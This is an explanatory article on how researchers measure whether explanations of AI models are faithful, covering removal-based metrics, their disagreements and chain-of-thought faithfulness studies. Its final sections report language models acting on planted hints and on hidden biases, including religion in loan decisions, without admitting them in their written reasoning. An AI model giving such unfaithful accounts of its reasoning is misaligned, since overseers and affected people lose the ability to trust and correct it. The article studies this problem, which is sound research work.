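# Measuring whether explanations of AI models are faithful

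## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

An explanation of an AI model's output is anything that someone offers as the reason for it, such as highlighted words, importance scores, or a written account. People want explanations because a modern model computes its outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers, and inspecting those numbers rarely shows why it produced a particular output. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Researchers have proposed many ways to score faithfulness, but they disagree about how useful the scores are.

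Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen loan applications, and the model denies a loan to a 67-year-old with a modest income. Age decided the case, because the model would have approved the same application from a 40-year-old. The bank's notice gives "low income" as the reason. That explanation is plausible, since the applicant's income is modest and lenders do turn people down over income, but it is unfaithful because it misreports why the model denied the loan. Faithfulness is separate from whether the denial was correct. The notice is unfaithful even if the applicant would have defaulted and the model was right to deny the loan. If the applicant would have repaid the loan, a notice citing age would have been a faithful explanation of a mistaken decision.

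In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a test of faithfulness should not use the correct answers. Wrong outputs need explaining as much as right ones, and a comparison with correct answers brings in people's beliefs about what the model should have done. Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness from usefulness with an invented example, in which a system highlights random content words when its model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights more, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

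The loan case has real counterparts. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan files that differed in one attribute. One of the models was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025. In one pair, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed the model's decision from rejection to approval. Its written reasoning didn't mention religion in either case. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, once as an insurmountable concern and once as a concern outweighed by good creditworthiness. Across 2,500 files, the effect on approvals was small, at 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. But where the decision did flip, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that age can affect decisions too, with earlier language models favouring 25- and 45-year-olds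 over 65-year-olds.

US consumer lending rules prioritize faithfulness over plausibility. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons given for a denial to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender must name the real factor (the bureau's example is "age of automobile") even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The bureau withdrew its separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) says this requirement still stands.

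### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance. For the loan file, it might assign 0.6 to age, 0.1 to income and less to everything else; for a text of n words, it is a list of n numbers. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes several ways to compute these numbers. One is to delete or mask each word and record how much the output changes. Another is to calculate a gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. A third is to fit a simple, readable model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input. A fourth is to average each word's effect over many combinations of the other words, which is the idea behind Shapley values.

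A rationale is a selected part of the input, presented without attribution scores as the basis of the decision. It often consists of the k parts with the highest attributions.

A self-explanation is a free-text explanation, written in ordinary sentences, that a model gives of its own output. The model can first produce an answer y from the input x and then write an explanation z from both x and y, in which case z cannot have contributed to the answer. Or it can write z first and then produce y from x and z, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In this case z can influence the answer, but it may still be a rationalisation of an answer that the model would have given anyway.

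Descriptions of internal states are about a component inside the model, for instance "this unit becomes active when the text mentions old age". Such a description is faithful if it matches what the component responds to or does. A person who has only the model's inputs and outputs cannot check this directly.

### Why there is no answer key

Checking an explanation against a reference answer would require a true account of how the model produced its output, which is what the explanation was meant to supply. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) name this lack of ground truth as the main obstacle to evaluation. They add that the size of language models, and the secrecy around many of them, make gradient-based checks nearly impossible. Human judges cannot easily fill the gap, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation by looking at it would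 already understand the model. Researchers can sometimes construct a task so that the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have carried out, but Sun notes that the results are tied to that particular task.

So every general metric is a proxy. It measures something observable, such as a change in the output after an edit to the input, that researchers hope correlates with faithfulness.

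Suppose a model denies an application and the explanation is "low income." This could mean that a higher income would have changed the decision, that the low income was enough for a denial whatever else the file contained, or that income moved the model's score further than any other factor. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. Shanklin and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as an incompletely specified relation between explanation and model. Everyone agrees that the explanation must be accurate, but that requirement doesn't settle what the explanation means, which alternative inputs count as a test of it, or how to combine the results.

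The choice of alternatives alone can change whether an explanation counts as faithful. Income may account for most of the applicant's shortfall in score relative to a very comfortable borrower, but almost none of the shortfall relative to someone who barely passed. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second comparison for denial notices, because the notice should show the applicant where the file fell short of approval. If they are right, some metrics would disagree even if measurement were perfect. Metrics do disagree in practice, and those that remove parts of the input can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

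### Three assumptions beneath the proxies

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests in use by 2020 and found that they relied on three assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. An explanation is also unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own, and tests in which a person or a program tries to reproduce the model's decisions from the explanation are based on this second consequence. The loan case shows a weakness in the assumption. If everyone in the population started work at 20, a model that uses age and another that uses years since first employment could make the same decision on every file. Their calculations would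 still differ, and a method that correctly reported the difference would be judged unfaithful.

Under the prediction assumption, a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore counts as unfaithful if it gives different reasons for near-identical inputs that produce the same output.

An audit of mortgage decisions shows both the appeal of this test and its limits. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models two versions of each of 8,373 real applications. The applicant's finances were identical in both, but one version listed a neighbourhood with many minority residents and the other a mostly white one. Mistral-7B denied the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it denied both, it gave significantly more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood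 version in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group that the audit compared. Under the prediction assumption, this is evidence that the stated reasons were unfaithful, since the applicant's finances had not changed. However, the reasons could still be faithful if the neighbourhood changed how much weight the model gave to the same debts, because the two applications would then not have been similar for the model. The test cannot show whether this happened.

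The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Feature attributions need something like it, as do tests that erase the top-scoring words and check whether the decision changes. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which independence fails. A short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither has any effect alone. Past delinquency adds 3 points by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect evenly, giving 2 points to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone does not solve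 the problem. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero.

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that no method would satisfy such assumptions everywhere. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information and must be wrong on some inputs, and a critic can always find such an input. They proposed that researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, rather than judge it as either faithful or not.

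Language models have since made the assumptions even harder to defend. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) object that the same model can give different answers and self-explanations when it receives the same input twice. This weakens the model assumption in practice, because a difference between two runs is then little evidence of whether two reasoning processes differ. Prompt sensitivity weakens the prediction assumption, since spacing, capital letters, a missing comma or the request for an explanation can change a model's output. The researchers also fault the linearity assumption, because a language model may use what it learned in training to give the same answer after the relevant words are removed.

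Prompt sensitivity seems to be a more serious problem for the assumption than random variation. A tester can handle random variation by running the model many times and comparing how often it denies the loan, instead of comparing single decisions, though this takes more computation. The mortgage audit instead used a setting that makes the model pick its most likely next word every time, so a given prompt always yields the same output. Neither remedy addresses prompt sensitivity. If a comma can flip a decision, two files that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model, and defining "similar" by the model's own responses would make the assumption true by definition. A tester can still measure how often meaningless edits change the decision, then check whether the edit of interest changes it more often.

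### Measuring information in bits

Some proxies look at how much an explanation reveals about the decision, and they borrow their units from information theory. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, build it up from single outcomes. An outcome with probability p(x) carries log₂(1/p(x)) bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more, and each halving of the remaining probability is worth one bit. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

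H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A model that denies half of all applicants has a decision entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. A model that denies a tenth of them has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because a guess of "approved" is usually right. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 gives entropy in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.693 nats.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

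I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y=y)

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent, and it is at most the smaller of the two entropies. It is also symmetric, so the decision provides exactly as much information about the explanation as the explanation does about the decision.

Now let the bank's model decide 100 applications and attach one of two remarks to each file.

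| Remark | Denied | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low income" | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| "Adequate income" | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Before reading the remark, an observer faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision. Among the files marked "low income", 80% are denials, and the remaining uncertainty is

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits.

The files marked "adequate income" have the opposite split, 20% to 80%, and the same entropy. The average entropy is therefore also 0.722 bits, so the explanation removes 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision.

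That calculation doesn't take causes into account. Suppose the model looks only at age and denies the 50 oldest applicants, of whom 40 happen to have low incomes, while 10 of the 50 younger ones do. The table would be the same as above. The remarks would still carry 0.278 bits of information about the decisions, but they would misstate the reason in every case. The mutual information would also be the same if "low income" had gone to 10 of the denied applicants and 40 of the approved ones, even though the remark would then be associated with approval instead of denial.

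### Reliability and validity

The example shows why a repeatable score can still mislead. Reliability is the repeatability of a measurement, and validity is whether it captures what it is meant to. The figure of 0.278 bits is perfectly reliable, since anyone who redoes the sum gets the same result. It is also a valid measure of how closely remark and decision go together, but it is not a valid measure of faithfulness if age determined the decision. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) states that a measurement must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability does not guarantee validity.

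When the correct explanation is unknown, reliability is the easier of the two to test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett et al., 2019) uses methods from psychological testing to examine metrics for saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images. It treats each image as a rater and checks whether a metric ranks attribution methods consistently across images. If the ranking changes from image to image, an average over images is a poor guide to any single case. The paper omits the most familiar check, repeating the same measurement, because its models and methods gave identical results each time. That check matters for language models that sample their answers, since their results can vary between runs.

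Evidence that a faithfulness metric is valid has to be indirect. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, use two standard tests: measures of the same property should agree (convergent validity), and measures of unrelated properties should not (divergent validity). Faithfulness metrics have trouble with the first test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to score better on one metric of chain-of-thought faithfulness and tracked their scores on others. Gains on one metric that edits the written reasoning did not consistently carry over to other metrics of the same type. Agreement would have been encouraging but not conclusive, because two metrics that both reward association would wrongly agree that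 "low income" explains the bank's decisions.

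## What happens to the decision when the cited evidence is removed?

The bank's remarks about income correlated with its decisions, although the model used only age. Blanking out income and age in turn on every file would have exposed this, because the decisions would have changed only when age was missing. Removal tests apply the same idea to rationales and feature attributions.

The tester first runs the model on the full input and records the score, usually a probability, that the model assigns to its answer. If the explanation is a feature attribution, the tester turns it into a rationale by taking the words with the highest attributions. The tester then deletes either the rationale or everything else, runs the model again, and compares the two scores. Both scores are for the original answer, even if the model now gives another answer a higher score.

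DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, defined a metric for each kind of deletion:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Here x is the input, R is the rationale, and s is the model's probability for its original answer. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model lost confidence without the rationale. Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it has only the rationale, so a low score is good, and a perfectly sufficient rationale scores 0. Either score can be negative if the deletion makes the model more confident. Both formulas need an explanation made of pieces of the input, so for free-text explanations researchers define sufficiency in terms of information instead.

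To test a feature attribution this way, researchers have to decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average length of the rationales that people had marked in the same dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They used the second approach on film reviews to compare three attribution methods with random scores. Removing the top words according to LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single input, lowered the probability by 0.187, against 0.058 for random words. Keeping only LIME's words lowered it by 0.093, against 0.330 for random ones. Attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each word, were more plausible than LIME, in that they matched human highlights better, but less faithful by this measure, with a comprehensiveness of 0.129.

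### When one phrase is enough

Take the review "This two-hour film has superb acting, and I laughed throughout." Suppose that a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if the review contains either "superb acting" or "I laughed throughout", and 0.05 if it contains neither. Another model needs both phrases to reach 0.95 and otherwise stays at 0.05. The two metrics then give these scores:

| Rationale | Either phrase is enough: comprehensiveness | Either phrase is enough: sufficiency | Both phrases needed: comprehensiveness | Both phrases needed: sufficiency |
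|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb acting" | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both phrases | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "two-hour film" | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

For the model that accepts either phrase, "superb acting" has perfect sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness. Deleting it changes nothing, because "I laughed throughout" is enough to produce the same verdict. Comprehensiveness alone therefore can't distinguish it from "two-hour film", which has no effect on the decision. For the model that needs both phrases, "superb acting" has the highest possible comprehensiveness but the worst possible sufficiency, so sufficiency alone can't distinguish it from "two-hour film".

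None of these scores is a mistake. Citing "superb acting" as sufficient for the verdict is faithful to the model that accepts either phrase, while citing it as necessary is faithful only to the model that needs both.

The example also shows why scores for different models are hard to compare. Suppose an attribution correctly ranks the two phrases above all other words, and a tester removes one phrase and then both. For the model that accepts either phrase, the falls are 0 and 0.90, an average of 0.45. For the model that needs both, each fall is 0.90, so the same perfect ranking scores twice as high. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates the problem with toy models and proposes rescaling each score between the lowest and highest scores possible for the model, although finding those limits takes a lot of computation. The problem is relevant to work such as *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026),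 which uses comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how pruning parts of a language model affects the faithfulness of its explanations. Pruning may also change which scores are possible.

### Predicting the size of the change

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the set of words in the rationale. A feature attribution also contains numbers, and Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that tests them. Their infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions serve as predictions of how far the score will fall:

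INFD(φ) = E[(φᵀI − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

The perturbation I lists how much the tester subtracts from each feature, and E is the average over the perturbations the tester chooses. The predicted fall in s is φᵀI, the sum of each attribution in φ multiplied by the matching entry of I. The observed fall is s(x) − s(x − I). A perfect score is zero, which means the predicted and observed falls match for every perturbation.

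Which attribution has the best infidelity depends heavily on the perturbations the tester chooses. In the earlier example of the model that accepts either phrase, each phrase can be coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the tester removes only one phrase at a time, the score never falls, so the best attribution gives both phrases 0. Its infidelity is 0, a perfect result, even though it implies that neither phrase matters. If the tester always removes both, the score falls by 0.90, so any two attributions that add up to 0.90 are perfect, including 0.90 for one phrase and 0 for the other. If the tester removes the acting phrase, the laughing phrase and both equally often, the best attribution is 0.30 for each phrase, and even that has an infidelity of 0.09.

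Yeh and colleagues proved the general version of this. They derived a formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity under a given distribution of perturbations, and showed that several well-known methods are special cases. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular weighting of the sets of features removed together. A method can therefore do well because the tester happened to choose perturbations that suit it. For images, they recommended removing whole squares, since a single missing pixel's neighbours contain nearly the same information.

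All three metrics are still in use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports them for six language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such tests can penalise an attribution method merely because its scores lead the tester to remove a different amount of information. It adds a correction for the expected loss.

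### Eight metrics in one form

Shanklin and colleagues described eight faithfulness metrics in terms of the same three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester runs the model on. The assessment is the rule for what counts as a good response to each input. The aggregation combines the assessments into a single score.

| Metric | Comparisons | Good response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
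| Infidelity | Chosen perturbations | Fall matches the predicted fall | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, reset to a baseline | Fall tracks the set's total attribution | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | Large fall | Mean |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked parts scrambled, step by step | Large fall | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | Large change, up or down | Mean |
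| Sufficiency | Everything but the rationale deleted | Small fall | Mean |
| Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | High score | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Small change, up or down | Mean |

They also proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings of attributions. Their proof uses a model with four features, all present, and a score of 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The proof compares three attributions of that score, labelled A, B and C here, and the rationale for each is its top two features.

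| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Attribution A gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is zero, which is better than B's. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, while features 2 and 3 alone produce a score of 7, so B has better sufficiency. Any two of the metrics rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders.

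In the proof, removing a feature never raises the model's score, and the calculation involves no sampling error. The proof shows that better measurement cannot get rid of reversals, but it does not show how often they happen with real models.

Shanklin and colleagues use this to explain why researchers disagree. In their view, researchers share a concept of faithfulness but fill in its details differently because the concept is incompletely specified, as the two readings of "superb acting" illustrate. Shanklin and colleagues see no rival concepts, because every metric on their list checks a claim about the model against the model's scores. They also rule out the possibility that the metrics measure the same quantity with different amounts of error, because each metric defines a different quantity.

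The case against rival concepts is weaker than the case against error. The common form admits only metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on original and altered inputs, so all the metrics it covers necessarily share that standard. Someone who thinks an explanation is faithful only if the model uses it in its internal calculation holds a rival concept, and a metric built on that view would not fit the form. Shanklin and colleagues, however, limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales for prediction models.

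### What a credit-denial notice can settle

The setting in which an explanation is used may settle some of the choices that faithfulness leaves open. Shanklin and colleagues test this on a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing credit-denial notices. The procedure groups related entries into factors such as credit history and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shapley values then divide the difference in risk score among the factors, and the notice lists the few with the largest shares.

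Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure ranks possible notices exactly as a faithfulness metric would, although it doesn't explicitly include one. Computing that metric involves replacing random groups of the applicant's factors with values from the reference profile. The metric is the correlation between the resulting fall in risk score and the share of the notice's factors that each group contains.

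In lending, a borrower who barely passed is a reasonable reference profile, partly because the comparison helps applicants see where they fell short. A denial notice also explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, which calls for a comparison with someone who was approved. One example in the official interpretation of the lending rules compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but another uses the average of all applicants, so the rules do not require a near-pass comparison. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a near-pass profile, although its published illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

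How to divide joint effects remains unsettled. Splitting them avoids counting one effect twice, but it can leave important factors off the notice, as happened with the short credit history and high credit use. The rules do not settle the question, because they do not require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against someone. Shanklin and colleagues also leave it open, along with the choice of assessment and aggregation. They ask evaluators to publish and justify their choices, which would at least let an applicant or a regulator dispute a specific one.

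### Is the model reacting to the missing words or to the damage?

Every removal test assumes that the model's response to an altered input reveals what it relied on in the original. But a review with half its words blanked out is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the model's training data. The score may fall because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is gone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier that was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, but the original network could not use it in that form.

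This damage can make a worthless explanation look good. In an artificial task where only 4 of 16 features carried information, Hooker and colleagues tested a ranking that put the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell soon after they began removing features, as it would for a good ranking. When they retrained the model, accuracy held steady until all 12 useless features were gone.

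Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought the objection needed a stronger argument. They pointed out that for any particular trained model, the cause of the fall is clear, because the tester replaced some words and the output changed. They argued instead that the size of the fall depends on things nobody means to measure. Suppose a model learned to judge the sentiment of single words and never saw a mask symbol in training. Its output for the mask symbol depends largely on its random starting values and training settings, but every removal score for that model includes this output.

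Whether removing words makes a text out-of-distribution depends on the model. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google, on short film reviews. They counted an altered review as out-of-distribution if it was harder for the model to predict than 99% of the originals. For the general-purpose version, replacing the top-ranked words with a symbol for unknown words made more than 97% of reviews out-of-distribution. For a version with extra training on the reviews, no removal method they tested did this to more than 2.3% of them.

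### The replies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to remove words in a way that keeps the text more familiar to the model. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods, using a model's accuracy after random removals as a sign of how familiar the altered text was. The two best methods were replacing the words with mask symbols and stopping the model from attending to them. Replacing the words' numerical representations with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask symbols did. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead rescales the model's output probabilities without changing its weights. Both remedies work on an existing model, but the model still has to process an input that its training did not prepare it for.

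Hooker and colleagues' own solution was to remove the top-ranked features from every training and test example, train a new model on what is left, and measure how far its accuracy falls. Under this test, three widely used attribution methods that had seemed to work without retraining did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) rates the approach among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar inputs.

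Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. More seriously, the test measures a different model from the one that needs explaining. If "superb acting" is removed from every review, a new model can learn to rely on "I laughed throughout", and its accuracy will stay high even if the original model used only the acting phrase. The pattern of removal can also give away the answer. If an attribution method marks the outline of a bird, deleting those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) separates the information in the removed pixels from the information in the shape of the gap, and fills gaps with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels to hide their shape. This also avoids retraining, but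 as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, the method relies on properties of images and does not carry over to other data.

Another response is to train the model on text with missing words before testing it. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, and the models handled removals far better. The faithfulness scores changed sharply. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the best rationales from a random search had a comprehensiveness of 55.78 points for the ordinary models and 31.62 for the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues attribute such gaps to the ordinary models' erratic responses to strange inputs, which make it easier to find words whose removal produces an extreme score. High scores can therefore arise without anyone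 trying to inflate them.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended this training to every level of removal, from none of the words to all of them, and added a statistical check that the masked inputs resemble the model's training data. They also recalculated the attributions after each round of masking, so that once one of two duplicate phrases was masked, the other would be credited with its importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further by defining an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of alterations and the model's training included inputs altered in that way.

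For a developer who controls the training, this looks like the best of the replies, because it lowers accuracy only slightly and the model tested is the one people will use. It doesn't help an auditor who has to examine a bank's existing model.

An auditor can instead replace the cited words with natural ones. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mask the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest and have a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps with text that suits the opposite verdict. If the verdict does not flip, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. A better attribution method should flip the verdict with fewer words replaced. With their two smaller editors, at most 2.6% of the edited reviews were out-of-distribution, even for the general-purpose model. For the version with extra training, the editor had to replace 33.5% of the words on average using one gradient-based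 method's ranking and 44.6% using a random ranking. Two popular methods, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, were no better than random, at 44.1% and 45.7%.

This approach requires training an editor, and *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) objects that replacements from a generative model give the tester less precise control over what changes. Editing also tests something different from deletion. Changing "superb acting" to "wooden acting", for example, removes a reason for praise and adds a reason for criticism. A model might keep its verdict when "superb acting" is deleted, because "I laughed throughout" is enough to support it, but change its verdict after the edit.

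## Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

Removal tests do not suit self-explanations, but a tester can still change one factor in the input, run the model again in a fresh session and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the tester checks whether the new explanation mentions that factor. The loan audit involving applicants' religion worked this way.

The counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates the procedure by inserting random adjectives and adverbs. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The model was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and was asked whether this implied that the man was outdoors. It assigned a probability of 99.8% to "neutral", meaning that the description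 left the question open. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the colour. Few people would have thought to test "greyish", so it helps to try many changes and see which ones affect the answer.

### Planted hints

Random words rarely change an answer, but hints often do. In an experiment published in April 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, on multiple-choice questions with added hints. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another put the answer in made-up metadata, and a third gave the answer along with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized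 access to the system. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. The researchers first checked that the models used the hints, then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them.

Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the more worrying hints, such as the one about unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Anthropic acknowledged that quizzes with planted hints are contrived. The questions were also easy enough that the models could use a hint without writing about it, which may not be possible on harder tasks.

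Both models are now old. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the test on 30 models with six kinds of hint. All 30 followed wrong hints some of the time. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones, which leaves fewer cases to score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

The replication also showed how much the score depends on the judge, the language model that checks whether each chain of thought acknowledges the hint. On the same transcripts, R1's faithfulness score was much lower with Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, as the judge than with the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The lower score was close to Anthropic's published 39%, so that figure may partly reflect the choice of judge. Redwood Research also found that R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had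 reported, but could not explain the difference.

### Contradictory answers

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unmentioned influences without planting any. They asked ordinary comparison questions in both orders, so that a consistent model would answer yes to one and no to the other. In one pair, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in the response printed in the paper it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the printed response to that question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

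The study covered 15 models and 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten responses to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question with the lower accuracy was one where this leaning pointed to the wrong answer.

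GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget had the lowest, at 0.04% (two pairs). The researchers then collected 100 responses per question from the eight models with the lowest rates. On average, 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions, so roughly a quarter of them may have been due to chance.

Here the unmentioned factor is a general leaning towards yes or no, which the researchers infer from the pattern of answers. Arcuschin and colleagues also consider that the order of the words might instead affect which facts the model recalls. A model that recalls the wrong release date for a film and reasons correctly from it has made a mistake, but its explanation may be faithful. In the typical model, 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved only inconsistent facts. The researchers suspect that even there the model selected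 facts to fit a preferred answer, because the facts were right in one version and wrong in the other. That is weak evidence, since the three conditions already select pairs in which the model does well on one version and badly on the other. Two other findings are more persuasive. In 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The researchers could also partly detect the leaning in the model's internal states before it began to reason.

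### From "not mentioned" to "unfaithful"

Leaving a factor out of an explanation is evidence of unfaithfulness only if that factor caused the answer to change. A correct hint can only be tested on a question that the model got wrong without it, but a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second try. When Redwood Research asked these questions five times in total without a hint, the models answered about 41% of them correctly at least once. On those questions, a model may reach the answer without using the hint, and the test would still mark it as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

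Removing those questions raised almost every model's score for correct hints. All 30 models still acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, but the median gap fell from 34 to 19 percentage points. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that a correct hint can lead the model to a sound argument for the answer. The written argument may then have contributed to the answer, even though the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint that prompted it.

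The size of the effect matters too. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, observe that the counterfactual test counts a word as important if it raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, because the top answer changes, but not if it raises the probability from 1% to 49%. An explanation that omits a word with a two-point effect may still give the main reasons for the answer, so it is better described as incomplete than as false.

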